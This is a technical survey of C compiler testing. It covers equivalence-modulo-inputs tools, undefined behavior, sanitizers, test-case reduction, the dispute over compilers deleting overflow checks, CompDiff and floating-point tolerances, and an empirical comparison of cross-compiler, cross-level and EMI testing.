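Orion derived the second program from a Csmith seed of 2,985 lines. The variant that failed had 2,015 lines, and Le and colleagues reduced it to three nested loops that use only global `int` variables. With the two inner loops rewritten as `while` loops, the code is:

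```c
for (b = 4; b > -30; b--)
  while (c)
    while (1) {
      e = a > 2147483647 - b;  // never reached
      if (d) break;
    }
```

C initializes global variables to 0, so `c` is 0 and the body of the second loop never runs. The program should count `b` down from 4 to −30 and exit. With optimization on, GCC 4.8 compiled it into a program that never stops.

The cause is the expression `2147483647 - b`. Its value does not change inside the innermost loop, so GCC moved it to the body of the outermost loop to avoid computing it repeatedly. There it runs on every pass. On the sixth pass `b` is −1, so the result is 2,147,483,648, one more than an `int` can hold. GCC detected this overflow in its own rewritten code and treated it as undefined behavior in the program. At -O2 it also printed a warning.

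Le and colleagues do not explain how this produced an endless loop. A compiler is allowed to assume that overflow never happens, so it probably inferred that `b` never reaches −1. The test `b > -30` would then always be true, and the compiler could remove the only way out of the loop.

The original program had other statements in the innermost loop that would have changed `b`, so GCC could not move the expression. Those statements never ran, and Orion deleted them.

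### Eleven months of testing

Le and colleagues sent 195 bug reports to the developers of GCC and LLVM in about eleven months. By March 2014 the developers had confirmed 147 as separate bugs and fixed 110 of them. They had marked 35 reports as duplicates and had not yet responded to the other 13. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were wrong-code bugs, 33 were compiler crashes and 19 were performance bugs, where the compiler hung or took far too long.

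Wrong-code bugs made up 65% of the total, compared with 34% of the GCC and LLVM bugs that Yang and colleagues reported with Csmith. This fits the idea that EMI variants test the optimizer especially hard, as does the fact that 66 of the 79 confirmed GCC bugs were in GCC's two main optimization components. The percentages do not show which tool finds more bugs in equal time, because the two teams tested different compiler versions for different periods.

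Le and colleagues' results give little support for their claim that EMI tests compilers on code that people really write. Only one of the 195 reports came from an open-source project, the compression program gzip, and three came from compiler test suites. The other 191 came from Csmith programs, which averaged 4,590 lines, 1,327 of them never run. Variants of real projects produced many disagreements, but the team could not shrink the programs enough to report them. The test suites soon stopped revealing new bugs because their programs are short and contain little code that never runs.

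### Athena: inserting code and moving away from the seed

A program has a limited number of statements to delete. *Finding Deep Compiler Bugs via Guided Stochastic Program Mutation* (Le, Sun and Su, 2015) describes Athena, which can also insert statements into the parts of a program that never run. Athena collects statements from the seed program and stores each one with its requirements, such as an integer variable, an array of a certain type or a surrounding loop. It inserts a statement only where the program meets those requirements, and renames the statement's variables to fit.

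Athena crashed LLVM by changing one statement in a branch that never ran. It replaced `f[0].f0 = b` with `f[0] = f[b]`, where `b` was −1. Reading element −1 of an array is undefined behavior, but the program never did so, and LLVM should have compiled it. Instead, the optimizer assumed that the index could not be negative, and the compiler stopped with an error.

Athena also makes its changes in sequence, each one starting from an earlier variant. To steer the sequence, it scores how far a variant Q has moved from its seed P:

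Δ(Q; P) = α · d(blocks) + β · d(edges) − γ · (difference in size)

Blocks are stretches of code without jumps, and edges are the possible jumps between them. The distance d is 1 minus the fraction of the distinct items that appear in both programs. If each program has ten blocks and they share eight, there are twelve distinct blocks, so the distance is 1 − 8/12, or one third. The team set α and β to 0.5 and chose γ to keep programs below about 500 KB, because larger ones took too long to compile.

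Athena tests the compiler on every new candidate Q\*, then decides whether to continue from it or from the current variant Q. It moves to Q\* with probability

min(1, exp(σ · (Δ(Q\*; P) − Δ(Q; P)))),

where σ is a constant. A candidate that is further from the seed is always accepted. One that is closer is accepted only some of the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing random samples that favor high scores.

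In 19 months Athena found 72 confirmed bugs, and GCC's developers gave 17 of its 40 GCC bugs their highest priority. The team then ran Athena and Orion for a week on the original seeds for 15 of these bugs. Athena found 11 of the bugs again and Orion found 2. The choice of seeds favored Athena, which had already found all 15. Orion also neither inserts code nor makes changes in sequence, so the experiment does not show how much the distance score contributed.

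### Hermes: changing code that runs

Changes to code that never runs can also miss compiler bugs. The compiler may detect that the code is unreachable and remove it, along with the change. If the compiler keeps the code but mistranslates it, the output will not reveal the error, because the mistranslated instructions never run.

Hermes, which Sun, Le and Su present in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation* (2016), inserts code at points that the program does reach. It first runs the seed and records every value that each integer variable takes at a sample of these points. It then uses the recorded values to write one of three kinds of code:

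- an `if` or `while` statement whose condition is always false, with a random body that never runs;
- an `if` with a condition that is always true, placed around an existing statement;
- an `if` with a condition that is always true and a new body, which saves a variable, changes it and afterwards restores it.

The conditions are true or false only for the recorded values, and the compiler usually cannot work this out. An example of the always-false kind led to GCC bug 66186. At one point in a program, `a` was always 0 and `c` was always 65,535, and Hermes inserted this:

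```c
if (a < 0)
  for (d = 0; d < 2; d++)
    if (f[c])
      break;
```

The array `f` has two elements, so `f[c]` is far out of range, but the program never evaluates it. GCC treated the read of `f[c]` as safe and moved it in front of the `if`, so the compiled program crashed.

The third kind of code runs, so it must not contain undefined behavior. Hermes builds its arithmetic expressions up from variables, combining two existing expressions at a time. It tries operators in random order until one is safe for every combination of recorded values. YARPGen does something similar, but it calculates the values while generating the program, whereas Hermes gets its starting values by running the seed.

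The validity guarantee now depends on Hermes applying C's rules correctly. One of the team's reports was invalid because a mistake in Hermes introduced undefined behavior.

| Tool | Reported | Confirmed | Fixed | Wrong code | Crashes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 195 | 147 | 110 | 95 | 33 | 19 |
| Athena | 83 | 72 | 68 | 28 | 39 | 5 |
| Hermes | 217 | 168 | 132 | 76 | 90 | 2 |

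Sun and colleagues give Hermes's testing period as 13 months, but the dates they list, mid-May 2015 to mid-March 2016, cover only ten. They also took 28 of the bugs Hermes found and ran Athena on the same seeds, with 100 attempts of 200 variants each. Athena triggered three of the bugs. Hermes had already succeeded on all of these seeds, just as Athena had already succeeded on the seeds used to compare it with Orion.

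The team also removed the inserted code piece by piece to see which kinds each of the 28 bugs needed. Five needed only the kind that changes and restores a variable. Fifteen, more than half, needed only code behind an always-false condition, which never ran. The compiler still had to take that code into account because it sat in the middle of code that did run.

The EMI project's page at UC Davis lists 1,602 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 1,007 of them fixed. The total covers all of the project's testing, which also used methods other than EMI.

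### Aiming at particular optimizations

Orion, Athena and Hermes make random changes and rely on some of them to trigger an interesting optimization, but many optimizations have strict conditions. Loop fusion, which merges two loops into one, needs two adjacent loops that run the same number of times. Zhou, Limpanukorn and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Testing of Compiler Optimizations via Grammar-Level Composition Styles*, found that after four hours of testing LLVM at -O3, an existing tool had not tested 47.5% of LLVM's optimization passes (the separate steps of the optimizer). One pass can remove the opportunity for another, and -O3 leaves some passes out.

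The tool Targetfuzz looks for structures such as adjacent loops in programs relevant to an optimization and rebuilds them inside other programs. It can also run a single pass directly, which reached all 37 of the sampled LLVM optimizations, while testing through the standard sequence of passes missed 12. But copying and moving code in this way generally changes what a program computes, so the original program's output can't serve as the expected output.

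In *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) alter a Csmith program until it meets the conditions for an optimization, then apply the optimization themselves in the source code. The programs before and after this second step should behave identically, so the team compiles both with the same settings and compares the results.

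One transformation, loop unrolling, repeats a loop's body several times per pass so that the program tests the loop condition less often. The method first counts how many times the loop runs. A loop that runs 12 times can become one that runs 4 times with three copies of the body. If the count is a prime number such as 13, the method unrolls 12 of the repetitions and leaves the last one separate. The other three transformations move an unchanging calculation out of a loop, move a condition out of a loop, and fuse two loops.

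In a preliminary evaluation, Wu and colleagues found five bugs that developers confirmed, three in GCC and two in LLVM. The GCC bug they print involves multiplying −66,265,337 by 122, which gives about −8.1 billion and overflows an `int`. With the multiplication inside a loop, the compiled program warned of the overflow. When the team moved it outside the loop and compiled at -O2, the warning disappeared because GCC had lost an overflow check. This is a real defect, but it is not a miscompilation of a valid program, and the C standard does not require two programs that overflow to behave alike. The team filters out seed programs with undefined behavior, but the method adds new arithmetic afterward.

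## When two compiled versions disagree, is the compiler at fault?

A disagreement between two compiled versions of a program can come from a compiler, the program itself or the conditions it ran under. Testers have to rule out the program and the conditions before they report a bug, because compiler developers ignore reports that rest on an invalid program. *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) cites the makers of the Keil C compiler, who say that fewer than 1% of the reports they receive describe real bugs.

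### Three ways correct compilers can differ

The C standard leaves compilers room to differ in three ways, and a tester has to treat each one differently.

| Class | What the standard requires | Example | In a test program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined behavior | Nothing | Signed integer overflow | The program must never execute it |
| Unspecified behavior | The compiler picks one of several options and need not be consistent | Order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments | The output must not depend on the choice |
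| Implementation-defined behavior | The compiler picks an option and documents it | Range of `int` and `char` | Allowed if the compared builds make the same choice |

*Finding Unstable Code via Compiler-Driven Differential Testing* (Li and Su, 2023) describes a bug in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, whose effect depends on the order in which the compiler evaluates a function's arguments. To print a line with two addresses, tcpdump calls the same function once for each address. The function writes its text into a shared buffer, so the later call overwrites the earlier one and the line shows the same address twice. Clang evaluates the arguments from first to last and GCC from last to first, so the Clang build repeats the second address and the GCC build repeats the first. Li and Su class this as undefined behavior, although Regehr and colleagues use argument order as their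 example of unspecified behavior. Under either label, both compilers are correct and the mistake was in tcpdump. Its developers fixed it, along with seven similar places in the code.

The same result can be a compiler bug in one program and correct in another if it depends on implementation-defined behavior. Ubuntu's GCC wrongly evaluated 1 > 255 as true when 255 was in an `unsigned char`. With a plain `char`, that result could have been correct, because C lets the compiler decide whether plain `char` is signed. A compiler that makes it signed normally stores 255 as −1, and 1 > −1 is true. A compiler that makes it unsigned returns false, so comparing the two would produce a false alarm. Wu and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of comparing different compilers, because testers must sort out such alarms by hand.

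Comparing one compiler's output across optimization levels mostly avoids the problem, since a compiler normally makes the same choices at every level. For example, Regehr and colleagues give a program that stores 30,155 in a 16-bit `short` and then reads 13 bits of the same memory as a signed number. The position of those bits is implementation-defined. On the x86-64 machines they used, the 13 bits hold 5,579 when read as an unsigned number, so the signed value is 5,579 − 8,192 = −2,613. GCC 4.4.0 at -O1 printed 30,155 instead, which was a bug.

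The example also shows that the standard itself can be unclear. Under an earlier text of C99, any union member other than the one last written had an unspecified value, which would have made the program a poor test. A later correction added a footnote that allows reading such a member.

### One overflow, two answers

Undefined behavior can make a single program contradict itself. In 2007 a GCC user, felix-gcc (2007), in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, complained about a function that works essentially like this:

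```c
int foo(int a) {
  assert(a + 100 > a);
  printf("%d %d\n", a + 100, a);
  return a;
}
```

The `assert` line should stop the program unless the sum is larger than `a`. When `a` is 2,147,483,647, the largest `int`, the sum does not fit, and the processor's addition wraps around to −2,147,483,549. Richard Biener, a GCC developer, compiled the program with GCC 2.95 and the option -O. The assertion did not stop the program, although the next line printed −2147483549 for the sum and 2147483647 for `a`. felix-gcc compiled the same code with the same version but without -O, and the assertion stopped the program. The two argued over whose facts were wrong until another developer suggested that -O explained the difference.

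The shorter expression `x + 1 > x` shows how this happens. Suppose `x` is `INT_MAX`, the largest `int`.

1. A compiler that translates the expression literally adds 1, and the processor wraps the sum around to `INT_MIN`, −2,147,483,648. Since `INT_MIN` is not greater than `INT_MAX`, the result is false.
2. An optimizing compiler may assume that signed addition never overflows. Without overflow, `x + 1` is greater than `x` for every `x`, so the compiler replaces the whole comparison with "true".
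3. If the program also prints `x + 1`, the optimizing compiler still generates an addition for that line, and the program prints `INT_MIN`.

The standard allows all of this. GNU's *Signed Overflow Examples* adds that the undefined behavior can even take effect before the overflow happens.

The optimized version sometimes gives the less surprising result. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* uses the example `(i * 2000) / 1000`, which a compiler may simplify to `i * 2`. If `i` is 1,073,742, the multiplication in the original expression overflows and the result is −2,147,483, while the simplified expression gives the mathematically correct 2,147,484.

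Guninski (2019) found in *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475* that the assertion stops the program when Clang compiles it at -O0 but not at -O3. felix-gcc reported that GCC 4.1 removed the check even with the optimizer off. Comparing optimization levels would therefore reveal a disagreement for Clang but not for GCC 4.1, although the program is equally invalid under both.

### Judging a disagreement

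Testers can work through the possible causes in order, starting with the cheapest check.

1. Run each executable several times. If its own output varies, the comparison means little.
2. Recompile the program with warnings and sanitizers switched on. A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to a program, which report certain kinds of undefined behavior when they occur.
3. Run the program in an interpreter that follows a formal definition of C and stops at operations the definition does not cover.
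4. Build the program with a third compiler, or with other versions of the same one, and see which result is in the minority.
5. Shrink the program, and repeat the validity checks on every smaller version.

Step 1 catches programs whose behavior depends on their surroundings. In his blog post *Isolating a Free-Range Miscompilation*, Regehr lists the clock, the process ID (a number the operating system assigns to each running program) and the scheduling of threads (parts of a program that run at the same time). Sometimes the tester can remove the variation. Li and Su deleted the timestamps from the warnings of Wireshark, another network analyzer, before comparing its outputs. A time limit could also cut one program's output short, so they raised the limit until every build finished. Linux's randomization of memory addresses made certain compiler bugs appear in some runs and not in others, so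 Regehr and colleagues turned it off.

For step 3, Regehr and colleagues used two tools. KCC is an interpreter generated from a formal definition of C, and it gets stuck when a program does something that has no defined meaning. Frama-C analyzes the possible values of a program's variables, and the team gave it a faster interpreter mode for programs that, like Csmith's, take no input. They compared the two tools and found a few bugs in both. Some disagreements came from the C standard itself, such as one over `(s.f1=0) + (s.f2=0)`, where the two fields may share a byte of memory. The team could not always settle such cases, even by asking experts.

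The vote in step 4 also works with versions of one compiler. Regehr built GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, with 90 versions of LLVM between revisions 90,000 and 250,000. Only the builds from revisions 135,000 to 139,000 failed GMP's tests, which suggests that someone introduced a bug and later fixed it.

If a program is invalid, a majority vote among compilers can't show that the one in the minority is wrong. Even if several compilers keep the assertion in felix-gcc's program and only one deletes it, that one still follows the standard. GMP's developers attribute most problems with their library to compilers, but GMP used to contain undefined integer operations, and Regehr suspects that these caused some of the apparent miscompilations.

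### What sanitizers miss

Three sanitizers are widely used. AddressSanitizer (ASan) detects invalid memory accesses, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) detects overflow, division by zero and various other operations, and MemorySanitizer (MSan) detects some uses of uninitialized memory. A report from one of them is strong evidence that the program is invalid, but a run without reports does not show that the program is valid.

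Some kinds of undefined behavior have no sanitizer check. For example, Li and Su found that readelf, a tool for inspecting executable files, compares two pointers to different objects with `<=`. The standard leaves the result undefined, and different builds took different branches. Li and Su say nobody knows how to design a proper check for this problem.

Other checks are deliberately incomplete. To avoid false alarms, MSan reports an uninitialized value only when the program uses it to decide which way to branch. It therefore misses a bug in the image tool Exiv2, which reads a number from text. If the text is empty, the variable never receives a value, and Exiv2 prints whatever was in memory.

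A sanitizer also checks only what the program does on a given input. This limit matters less when judging a disagreement, because the program only needs to be valid on the input that caused the disagreement.

*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a translation of the CompCert compiler into the language Lean. The project's developers also compiled every test program using GCC and Clang with the sanitizers UBSan and ASan enabled. If a sanitizer reported something, they classified the program as undefined and did not count it as evidence that the translation corresponds to the original. They state that a program with no sanitizer report may still have undefined behavior.

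### Shrinking the program without spoiling it

Test-case reduction is largely trial and error. Delta debugging, an algorithm by Zeller and Hildebrandt, removes a chunk of the program and checks whether the bug remains. If the bug remains, the algorithm continues with the shorter program. If not, it restores the chunk and tries another. When no chunk of the current size can be removed, it tries smaller ones.

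This can replace the original bug with undefined behavior. Regehr and colleagues give the following example:

```c
int main (void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose a program returns 3 when compiled by a correct compiler and something else when compiled by a faulty one. The reducer tries deleting `x = 2;`. The program now reads a variable that has no value, and the team found that GCC and Clang gave different results for it on a common Linux platform even without optimization. Because the compilers still disagree, the reducer keeps the deletion. From then on it is shrinking an invalid program and is unlikely to return to a valid one.

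C-Reduce, the team's best tool, repeats a large set of transformations until none helps. Some only delete lines or replace a number with 0 or 1. Others resemble a compiler's rewriting, such as removing a parameter from a function and from every call to it. A few make the program longer at first so that later steps can remove more. After every change, a script written by the tester determines whether to keep the result. For miscompilations, the script first rejects programs that fail to compile or that trigger a reliable warning, then runs the slow check with KCC or Frama-C on the rest.

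The team tested C-Reduce on 41 Csmith programs that caused miscompilations, with a median size of 55,727 bytes. Berkeley delta, an existing line-based reducer, cut the median to about 6,500 bytes. C-Reduce cut it to 192 bytes in a median of seven minutes with Frama-C, and to 199 bytes in 72 minutes with KCC. The team repeated the reductions without KCC and Frama-C, using only compiler warnings, Clang's static analyzer and Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors at run time. Of the 41 reduced programs, 12 executed undefined behavior. The team believed that compiler developers would stop trusting a tester after fewer invalid reports than that.

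Developers will usually fix a compiler crash even if the program that causes it is invalid, so the team skipped the interpreters for the 57 crash cases, and C-Reduce reduced each one in under 20 minutes.

Regehr's GMP case shows how much harder this is with ordinary software. The failing test needed 128 source files, and each check took almost 40 seconds. The first reduction took days and removed more than 99% of the code, but when Regehr merged the remaining files into one, the bug disappeared. He started again by merging everything into one 800 KB file, which C-Reduce cut to just under 4 KB. When he left out the check for undefined behavior, he got a 1 KB program that misbehaved because it wrote outside the bounds of an object. With UBSan and ASan as the only check, the reductions kept introducing uninitialized variables and mismatched function pointers. Regehr's *Design and Evolution of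 C-Reduce (Part 1)* states that C-Reduce will almost certainly introduce undefined behavior unless the tester prevents it.

A valid reduced program may still trigger a different bug from the original. A compiler crash usually comes with an error message that identifies it, but a miscompilation produces no such message. Regehr and colleagues suggest fixing whatever bug the small program triggers and then checking whether the original program still fails.

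### The dispute over deleted security checks

Some programmers rely on overflow to detect an attack. Suppose a program receives a length `len` from outside and must check that `buf + len` is a sensible address. If `len` is large enough, the address wraps around the end of memory and ends up lower than `buf`, so the programmer writes `if (buf + len < buf)` to catch it. But C leaves pointer addition undefined unless the result is inside the same object or just past its end, so a compiler may assume the condition is false and delete the check without a warning.

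The CERT Coordination Center, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, warned about this in 2008 in *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks*. CERT wrote that the behavior was not strictly a vulnerability in the compilers but could create vulnerabilities in the programs they compiled. It recommended converting the pointers to integers before comparing them. For organizations with too much code to check, it recommended avoiding the compilers that made this optimization or, in some cases, using an older version.

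In *GCC vs. CERT*, Ian Lance Taylor, a GCC developer, argued that the check should test whether the address lies within the object, not whether it wraps. The programmer can compare `len` with the remaining space, as in `len > max - ptr`, without any overflow. The optimization also helps the compiler work out how many times a loop over a pointer will run. Taylor was most annoyed that CERT named only GCC when, he said, all popular optimizing compilers did the same. LXer's *GCC and pointer overflows* lists LLVM, Microsoft Visual C++ 2005 and three others. But Intel and Sun told CERT that their compilers had kept the check in the program CERT sent them, so Taylor's "all" was probably too strong.

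The developers who answered felix-gcc made the same case for signed integers. Programmers can test whether `a` is greater than `INT_MAX - 100` before adding, and those who want overflow to wrap around can compile with `-fwrapv`. One of the developers, Drea Pinski, added that GCC had made this optimization since 1994 and that wrapping by default would penalize people who had written their checks correctly.

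felix-gcc replied that most of the code at risk already existed and that he had not written it. Another commenter asked who was going to check millions of lines of it. felix-gcc also pointed out that `a + 100 < a` works without knowing the type of `a`, while a test against `INT_MAX` works only for an `int`. His main complaint, in a later comment, was about consistency. GCC does produce a negative number when the sum overflows, and then it deletes the test for a negative number. Taylor (2007) answered that this would be a fair complaint if overflow were implementation-defined, because the compiler would then have to settle on a result and keep to it. Since overflow is undefined, the compiler has no such duty.

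Microsoft's *Evil Compiler Tricks, and Checking for Pointer Math* objects more broadly that the standard also forbids optimizations from changing what a program observably does, but this rule protects only programs whose behavior the standard defines. An article at InformIT argues that such optimizations stop developers from reasoning about cause and effect in their own code, which is true even if the standard permits the optimizations.

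The two sides also disagreed about speed. felix-gcc timed his most performance-critical code, a library for large numbers, with and without -fwrapv. Adding two numbers took 82 cycles with wrapping and 84 without, and multiplying took 1,414 either way. Pinski said the gains would appear in loops with bounds-checked array access, and Taylor said others had shown -fwrapv slowing down SPEC, a standard set of benchmarks. *Undefined Behavior in C and C++* (2026) cites more recent results that found only small gains from such optimizations. If those results hold generally, the practical case for deleting the checks is weak, although the C standard still allows it.

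GCC's developers closed the report as invalid. After CERT's warning, they limited the pointer optimization to -O2 and above by default and offered an option to disable it. Compilers have since gone further. According to the draft release note in Wennborg (2025), *Add release note for pointer overflow optimization change*, Clang 20 reduces `ptr + unsigned_offset < ptr` to false. LLVM's *Clang 20.1.0 Release Notes* explain how to rewrite the check. They also describe a sanitizer option that detects the overflow and a new option, -fwrapv-pointer, that makes it well-defined.

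Compiler testers use the language standard to decide whether a compiler is at fault, because it is the only specification that both compilers are meant to follow. If two compiled versions disagree because one compiler deleted an overflow check, and the standard allows that, the disagreement is a false alarm for the testers. The program's owner still has a real defect, and comparing the compiled versions is a good way to find it.

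### Using disagreements to find faults in programs

Li and Su built a tool on this idea. CompDiff compiles a program with several compilers and optimization levels, runs every build on the same input, and reports any difference in output as a probable fault in the program. One of their examples is a function that prints `len` bytes of a buffer, starting at `offset`:

```c
if (offset + len > size || offset < 0 || len < 0)
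  return -1;
if (offset + len < offset)
  return -1;
dump(data + offset, len);
```

If `offset` is `INT_MAX - 100` and `len` is 101, the sum overflows to `INT_MIN`, which is not greater than `size`, so the first check passes. Clang keeps the second check at -O0, so the function returns −1. At -O2, Clang deletes that check, and the function prints memory from far outside the buffer.

By default, CompDiff builds each program ten times, using GCC and Clang at five optimization levels each. Li and Su first tested it on 18,142 small programs with known defects from the Juliet test suite, published by the US standards agency NIST. They compared it with ASan, UBSan and MSan combined. The table shows the share of defects each approach detected for most defect categories.

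| Defect | Sanitizers | CompDiff | Found only by CompDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 94% | 63% | 137 |
| Uninitialized memory | 7% | 92% | 882 |
| Integer errors | 33% | 11% | 31 |
| Division by zero | 54% | 29% | 5 |
| Null pointers | 92% | 93% | 3 |
| Accessing a non-struct as a struct | 49% | 99% | 40 |
| Misusing pointer subtraction to find a size | 0% | 100% | 18 |
| General undefined behavior | 36% | 92% | 293 |

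CompDiff does badly on integer errors because compilers often translate an overflow in the same way and a wrong value may never reach the output. CompDiff also depends on compilers exploiting the undefined behavior. Li and Su therefore recommend it as a complement to sanitizers.

They then combined it with AFL++, a fuzzer that generates inputs by altering earlier ones and keeps those that reach new code. The combination found 78 bugs in 23 open-source projects, including Wireshark, PHP and OpenSSL. Developers confirmed 65 of them (the paper's introduction says 66) and fixed 52. The sanitizers missed 36. The largest group, 27 bugs, involved uninitialized memory.

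Only three of the 78 were miscompilations, two by GCC and one by Clang, and all three appeared in the JavaScript interpreter MuJS. Li and Su designed CompDiff on the assumption that compilers are correct, while people who test compilers with Csmith assume that the program is valid. Each assumption fits the programs being tested. Csmith goes to great lengths to avoid undefined behavior, so a disagreement over a program it generates points to the compiler. Ordinary C programs are written with less care to avoid it, so a disagreement over one of them points to the program.

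Li and Su say that CompDiff has no false positives for programs whose output is deterministic. It reported nothing on the corrected versions of the Juliet programs. For the open-source projects, though, the claim follows partly from their definition, since they count any difference between builds as a defect. Six of the 78 reports concerned `__LINE__`, which gives the current line number in the source file and can have more than one value under the standard. Some builds of PHP reported an error on line 2 of a script when it was on line 3. The wrong line number is a nuisance for users, but it doesn't involve undefined behavior.

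### Floating-point results

Four of the 78 reports came from floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Clang at -O3 sometimes replaces a call to `pow`, which raises a number to a power, with the faster `exp2`, which computes powers of 2, and the last digits of the result can differ. Li and Su regard such differences as less serious than most other bugs. Developers confirmed three of the four, but only those of Brotli, a compression program, committed to a fix. In Brotli, a tiny difference had changed the algorithm's internal state, so different builds produced different compressed files.

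Two compiled versions of a program can give different numerical results because a computer rounds after almost every floating-point operation. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Normally a C compiler must keep the order in the source code, but GCC's option -ffast-math lets it regroup the additions. A tester who demands identical output would report the difference as a bug, although neither result is exact.

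The usual remedy is a tolerance. The tester accepts results a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ A + R · |b|,

where A is an absolute tolerance and R a relative one. With R at 0.00001, the two sums pass easily. If the program then subtracts 0.6 from each, the results are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 0. The relative part of the tolerance is now 0 because b is 0, so only A prevents a false alarm. But a larger A also hides more bugs. If A is 10⁻⁸, a miscompilation that returns 0 when the right answer is 5 × 10⁻⁹ goes unnoticed.

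Csmith's first version avoided the question by generating no floating-point numbers. Testers of neural network compilers cannot do this, because a network consists mostly of floating-point multiplications and additions. These compilers merge and regroup the operations for speed, so correct builds often give slightly different results. Rounding errors can also grow from one layer to the next, so a tolerance that suits a small network may be too strict for a deep one.

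Dividing 0 by 0 gives NaN ("not a number"), which does not equal anything, including itself, so a plain equality test reports a difference when both builds return NaN. If the tester treats two NaNs as equal, the test can miss a miscompilation in a later layer, because almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, and one that appears early in a network can spread to the output of both builds.

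Allowing for small numerical differences does not help when a program turns a number into a decision. If a program prints "yes" when the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 is greater than 0.6, one order of addition gives "yes" and another gives "no". Similarly, two builds of a neural network that picks the highest-scoring option can pick different options when the top scores are nearly tied. Language models choose each word from such scores, so two builds can give different answers without a fault in either.

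## Which comparison finds which bugs?

A tester with limited machine time has to choose among comparing compilers, comparing optimization levels and comparing equivalent programs. The bug totals for Csmith, YARPGen and Orion don't show which to choose, because the teams tested under different conditions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques*, ran all three methods on the same compilers with the same supply of programs.

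### Ninety hours per method

The team tested GCC 4.4.3 and LLVM 2.6, which implement the same C99 standard. Csmith supplied a fixed sequence of programs, and each method got through as much of the sequence as it could in 90 hours.

- For the cross-compiler comparison, the team built each program with GCC and LLVM at the same optimization level and compared the results. They did this at -O0, -O1, -Os, -O2 and -O3. If GCC and LLVM disagreed, the team took the answer from ICC, Intel's commercial compiler, as correct. They ran ICC with its optimizations off to make mistakes less likely.
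- For the cross-level comparison, they built each program with one compiler at the same five levels and compared the four optimized results with the -O0 result.
- For EMI, they made eight variants of each program by deleting statements that had not run, and compared each variant's result with the original's.

The team wrote their own EMI tool because Orion's code was not available. Orion checks every variant against the original program's -O0 output, but the paper's description suggests that the team's tool compared the variant and the original at the same optimization level. If so, it would miss bugs that affect both programs in the same way at -O3, which Orion would catch, and the experiment may understate what EMI can do.

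The team also needed a way to count bugs. To see how misleading the number of failing programs can be, they took five GCC bugs, each fixed by its own commit (a recorded change to the source code), and counted the test programs that had triggered each one. The counts were 17, 1, 1, 1 and 877.

They therefore counted fixes instead of failing programs. For each failing program, they found a later version of the compiler that handled it correctly. They then tested the version halfway between the failing one and the working one, and kept halving the gap until they found the commit that fixed the failure. With 1,000 commits in the gap, this takes about ten tests. Programs that lead to the same commit count as one bug.

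This method works only for bugs that someone has since fixed, so it suits old compilers. It counts too few bugs if one commit fixes several, but eleven of the commits in the study listed the bugs they fixed, and each listed only one. A program can also start working because an unrelated change hides the bug, and the method would count that change as a fix.

### What each comparison found

| | Cross-compiler | Cross-level | EMI |
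|---|---|---|---|
| GCC bugs | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| LLVM bugs | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| Total bugs | 26 | 31 | 16 |
| Bugs that neither other method found | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Programs that revealed a bug | 1,223 | 1,008 | 498 |
| Time to first GCC bug | 116 seconds | 84 seconds | 978 seconds |
| Time to first LLVM bug | 34 seconds | 3.2 hours | 4.9 hours |

The three methods found 41 different bugs between them. Cross-level comparison found the most bugs, although cross-compiler comparison found the most failing programs.

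The five bugs that only the cross-compiler comparison found were all in LLVM, which gave the same wrong answer at every optimization level, as Ubuntu's GCC did with 1 > 255. These bugs were probably easy to trigger. The cross-compiler comparison found 801 programs that revealed LLVM bugs, while the cross-level comparison found only 54, despite running more than twice as many programs. Most of the 801 therefore probably failed because of bugs that comparing levels cannot detect. This would also explain why the cross-compiler comparison found its first LLVM bug in 34 seconds, while the cross-level comparison took over three hours.

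Chen and colleagues conclude that cross-level comparison is better at finding bugs related to optimization, and cross-compiler comparison is better at finding the rest. This is partly true by definition, since they class a bug as related to optimization if comparing levels on the triggering program reveals a difference. The more informative result is that such bugs made up all 20 of the GCC bugs and 16 of the 21 LLVM bugs.

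### Why the strongest oracle found fewer bugs

The team also ran all three comparisons on the same programs, Csmith's originals and their EMI variants. This time the cross-compiler comparison found the most bugs (34), followed by the cross-level comparison (28) and the EMI comparison (16).

The order changed because the 90-hour test also depended on how many programs each method could test. The cross-compiler comparison builds each program 11 times: five with GCC, five with LLVM and one with ICC. The cross-level comparison builds it only five times. EMI needs 45 builds, because it compiles the original and eight variants at five levels each. In 90 hours of testing GCC, the cross-level comparison tested 62,552 programs, the cross-compiler comparison 27,990, and EMI 4,794 originals. Comparing levels misses some bugs that comparing compilers would catch in the same program, but it made up for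 this by testing more programs. In a statistical analysis of the results, the number of programs tested had a larger effect than the choice of oracle or the kind of program.

However, the cross-compiler comparison's 11 builds test two compilers at once. The paper gives the same number of programs, 27,990, for both GCC and LLVM, which suggests that a single 90-hour run covered both. The cross-level comparison had 90 hours for each compiler. If this reading is right, the cross-compiler comparison found 26 bugs in 90 hours and the cross-level comparison found 31 in 180, so the cross-compiler comparison was more productive for testing both compilers. Comparing levels would still be better for testing only GCC, since it found 18 GCC bugs and the cross-compiler comparison found 12.

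In the 90-hour test, EMI found five bugs that the other methods missed. In the test on identical programs, the other methods received the same variants and found all the bugs EMI found. EMI's advantage therefore came from its variants, and detecting the bugs did not require comparing the variants with their originals.

New programs revealed more bugs on average, though. The team tested 18,900 new Csmith programs and 18,900 variants in the same ways. The cross-compiler comparison found 20 bugs with the new programs and 14 with the variants, and the cross-level comparison found 15 and 10. Variants of one seed share most of their code, which may be why they revealed fewer. They still revealed some bugs that the new programs did not, five with the cross-compiler comparison and four with the cross-level comparison.

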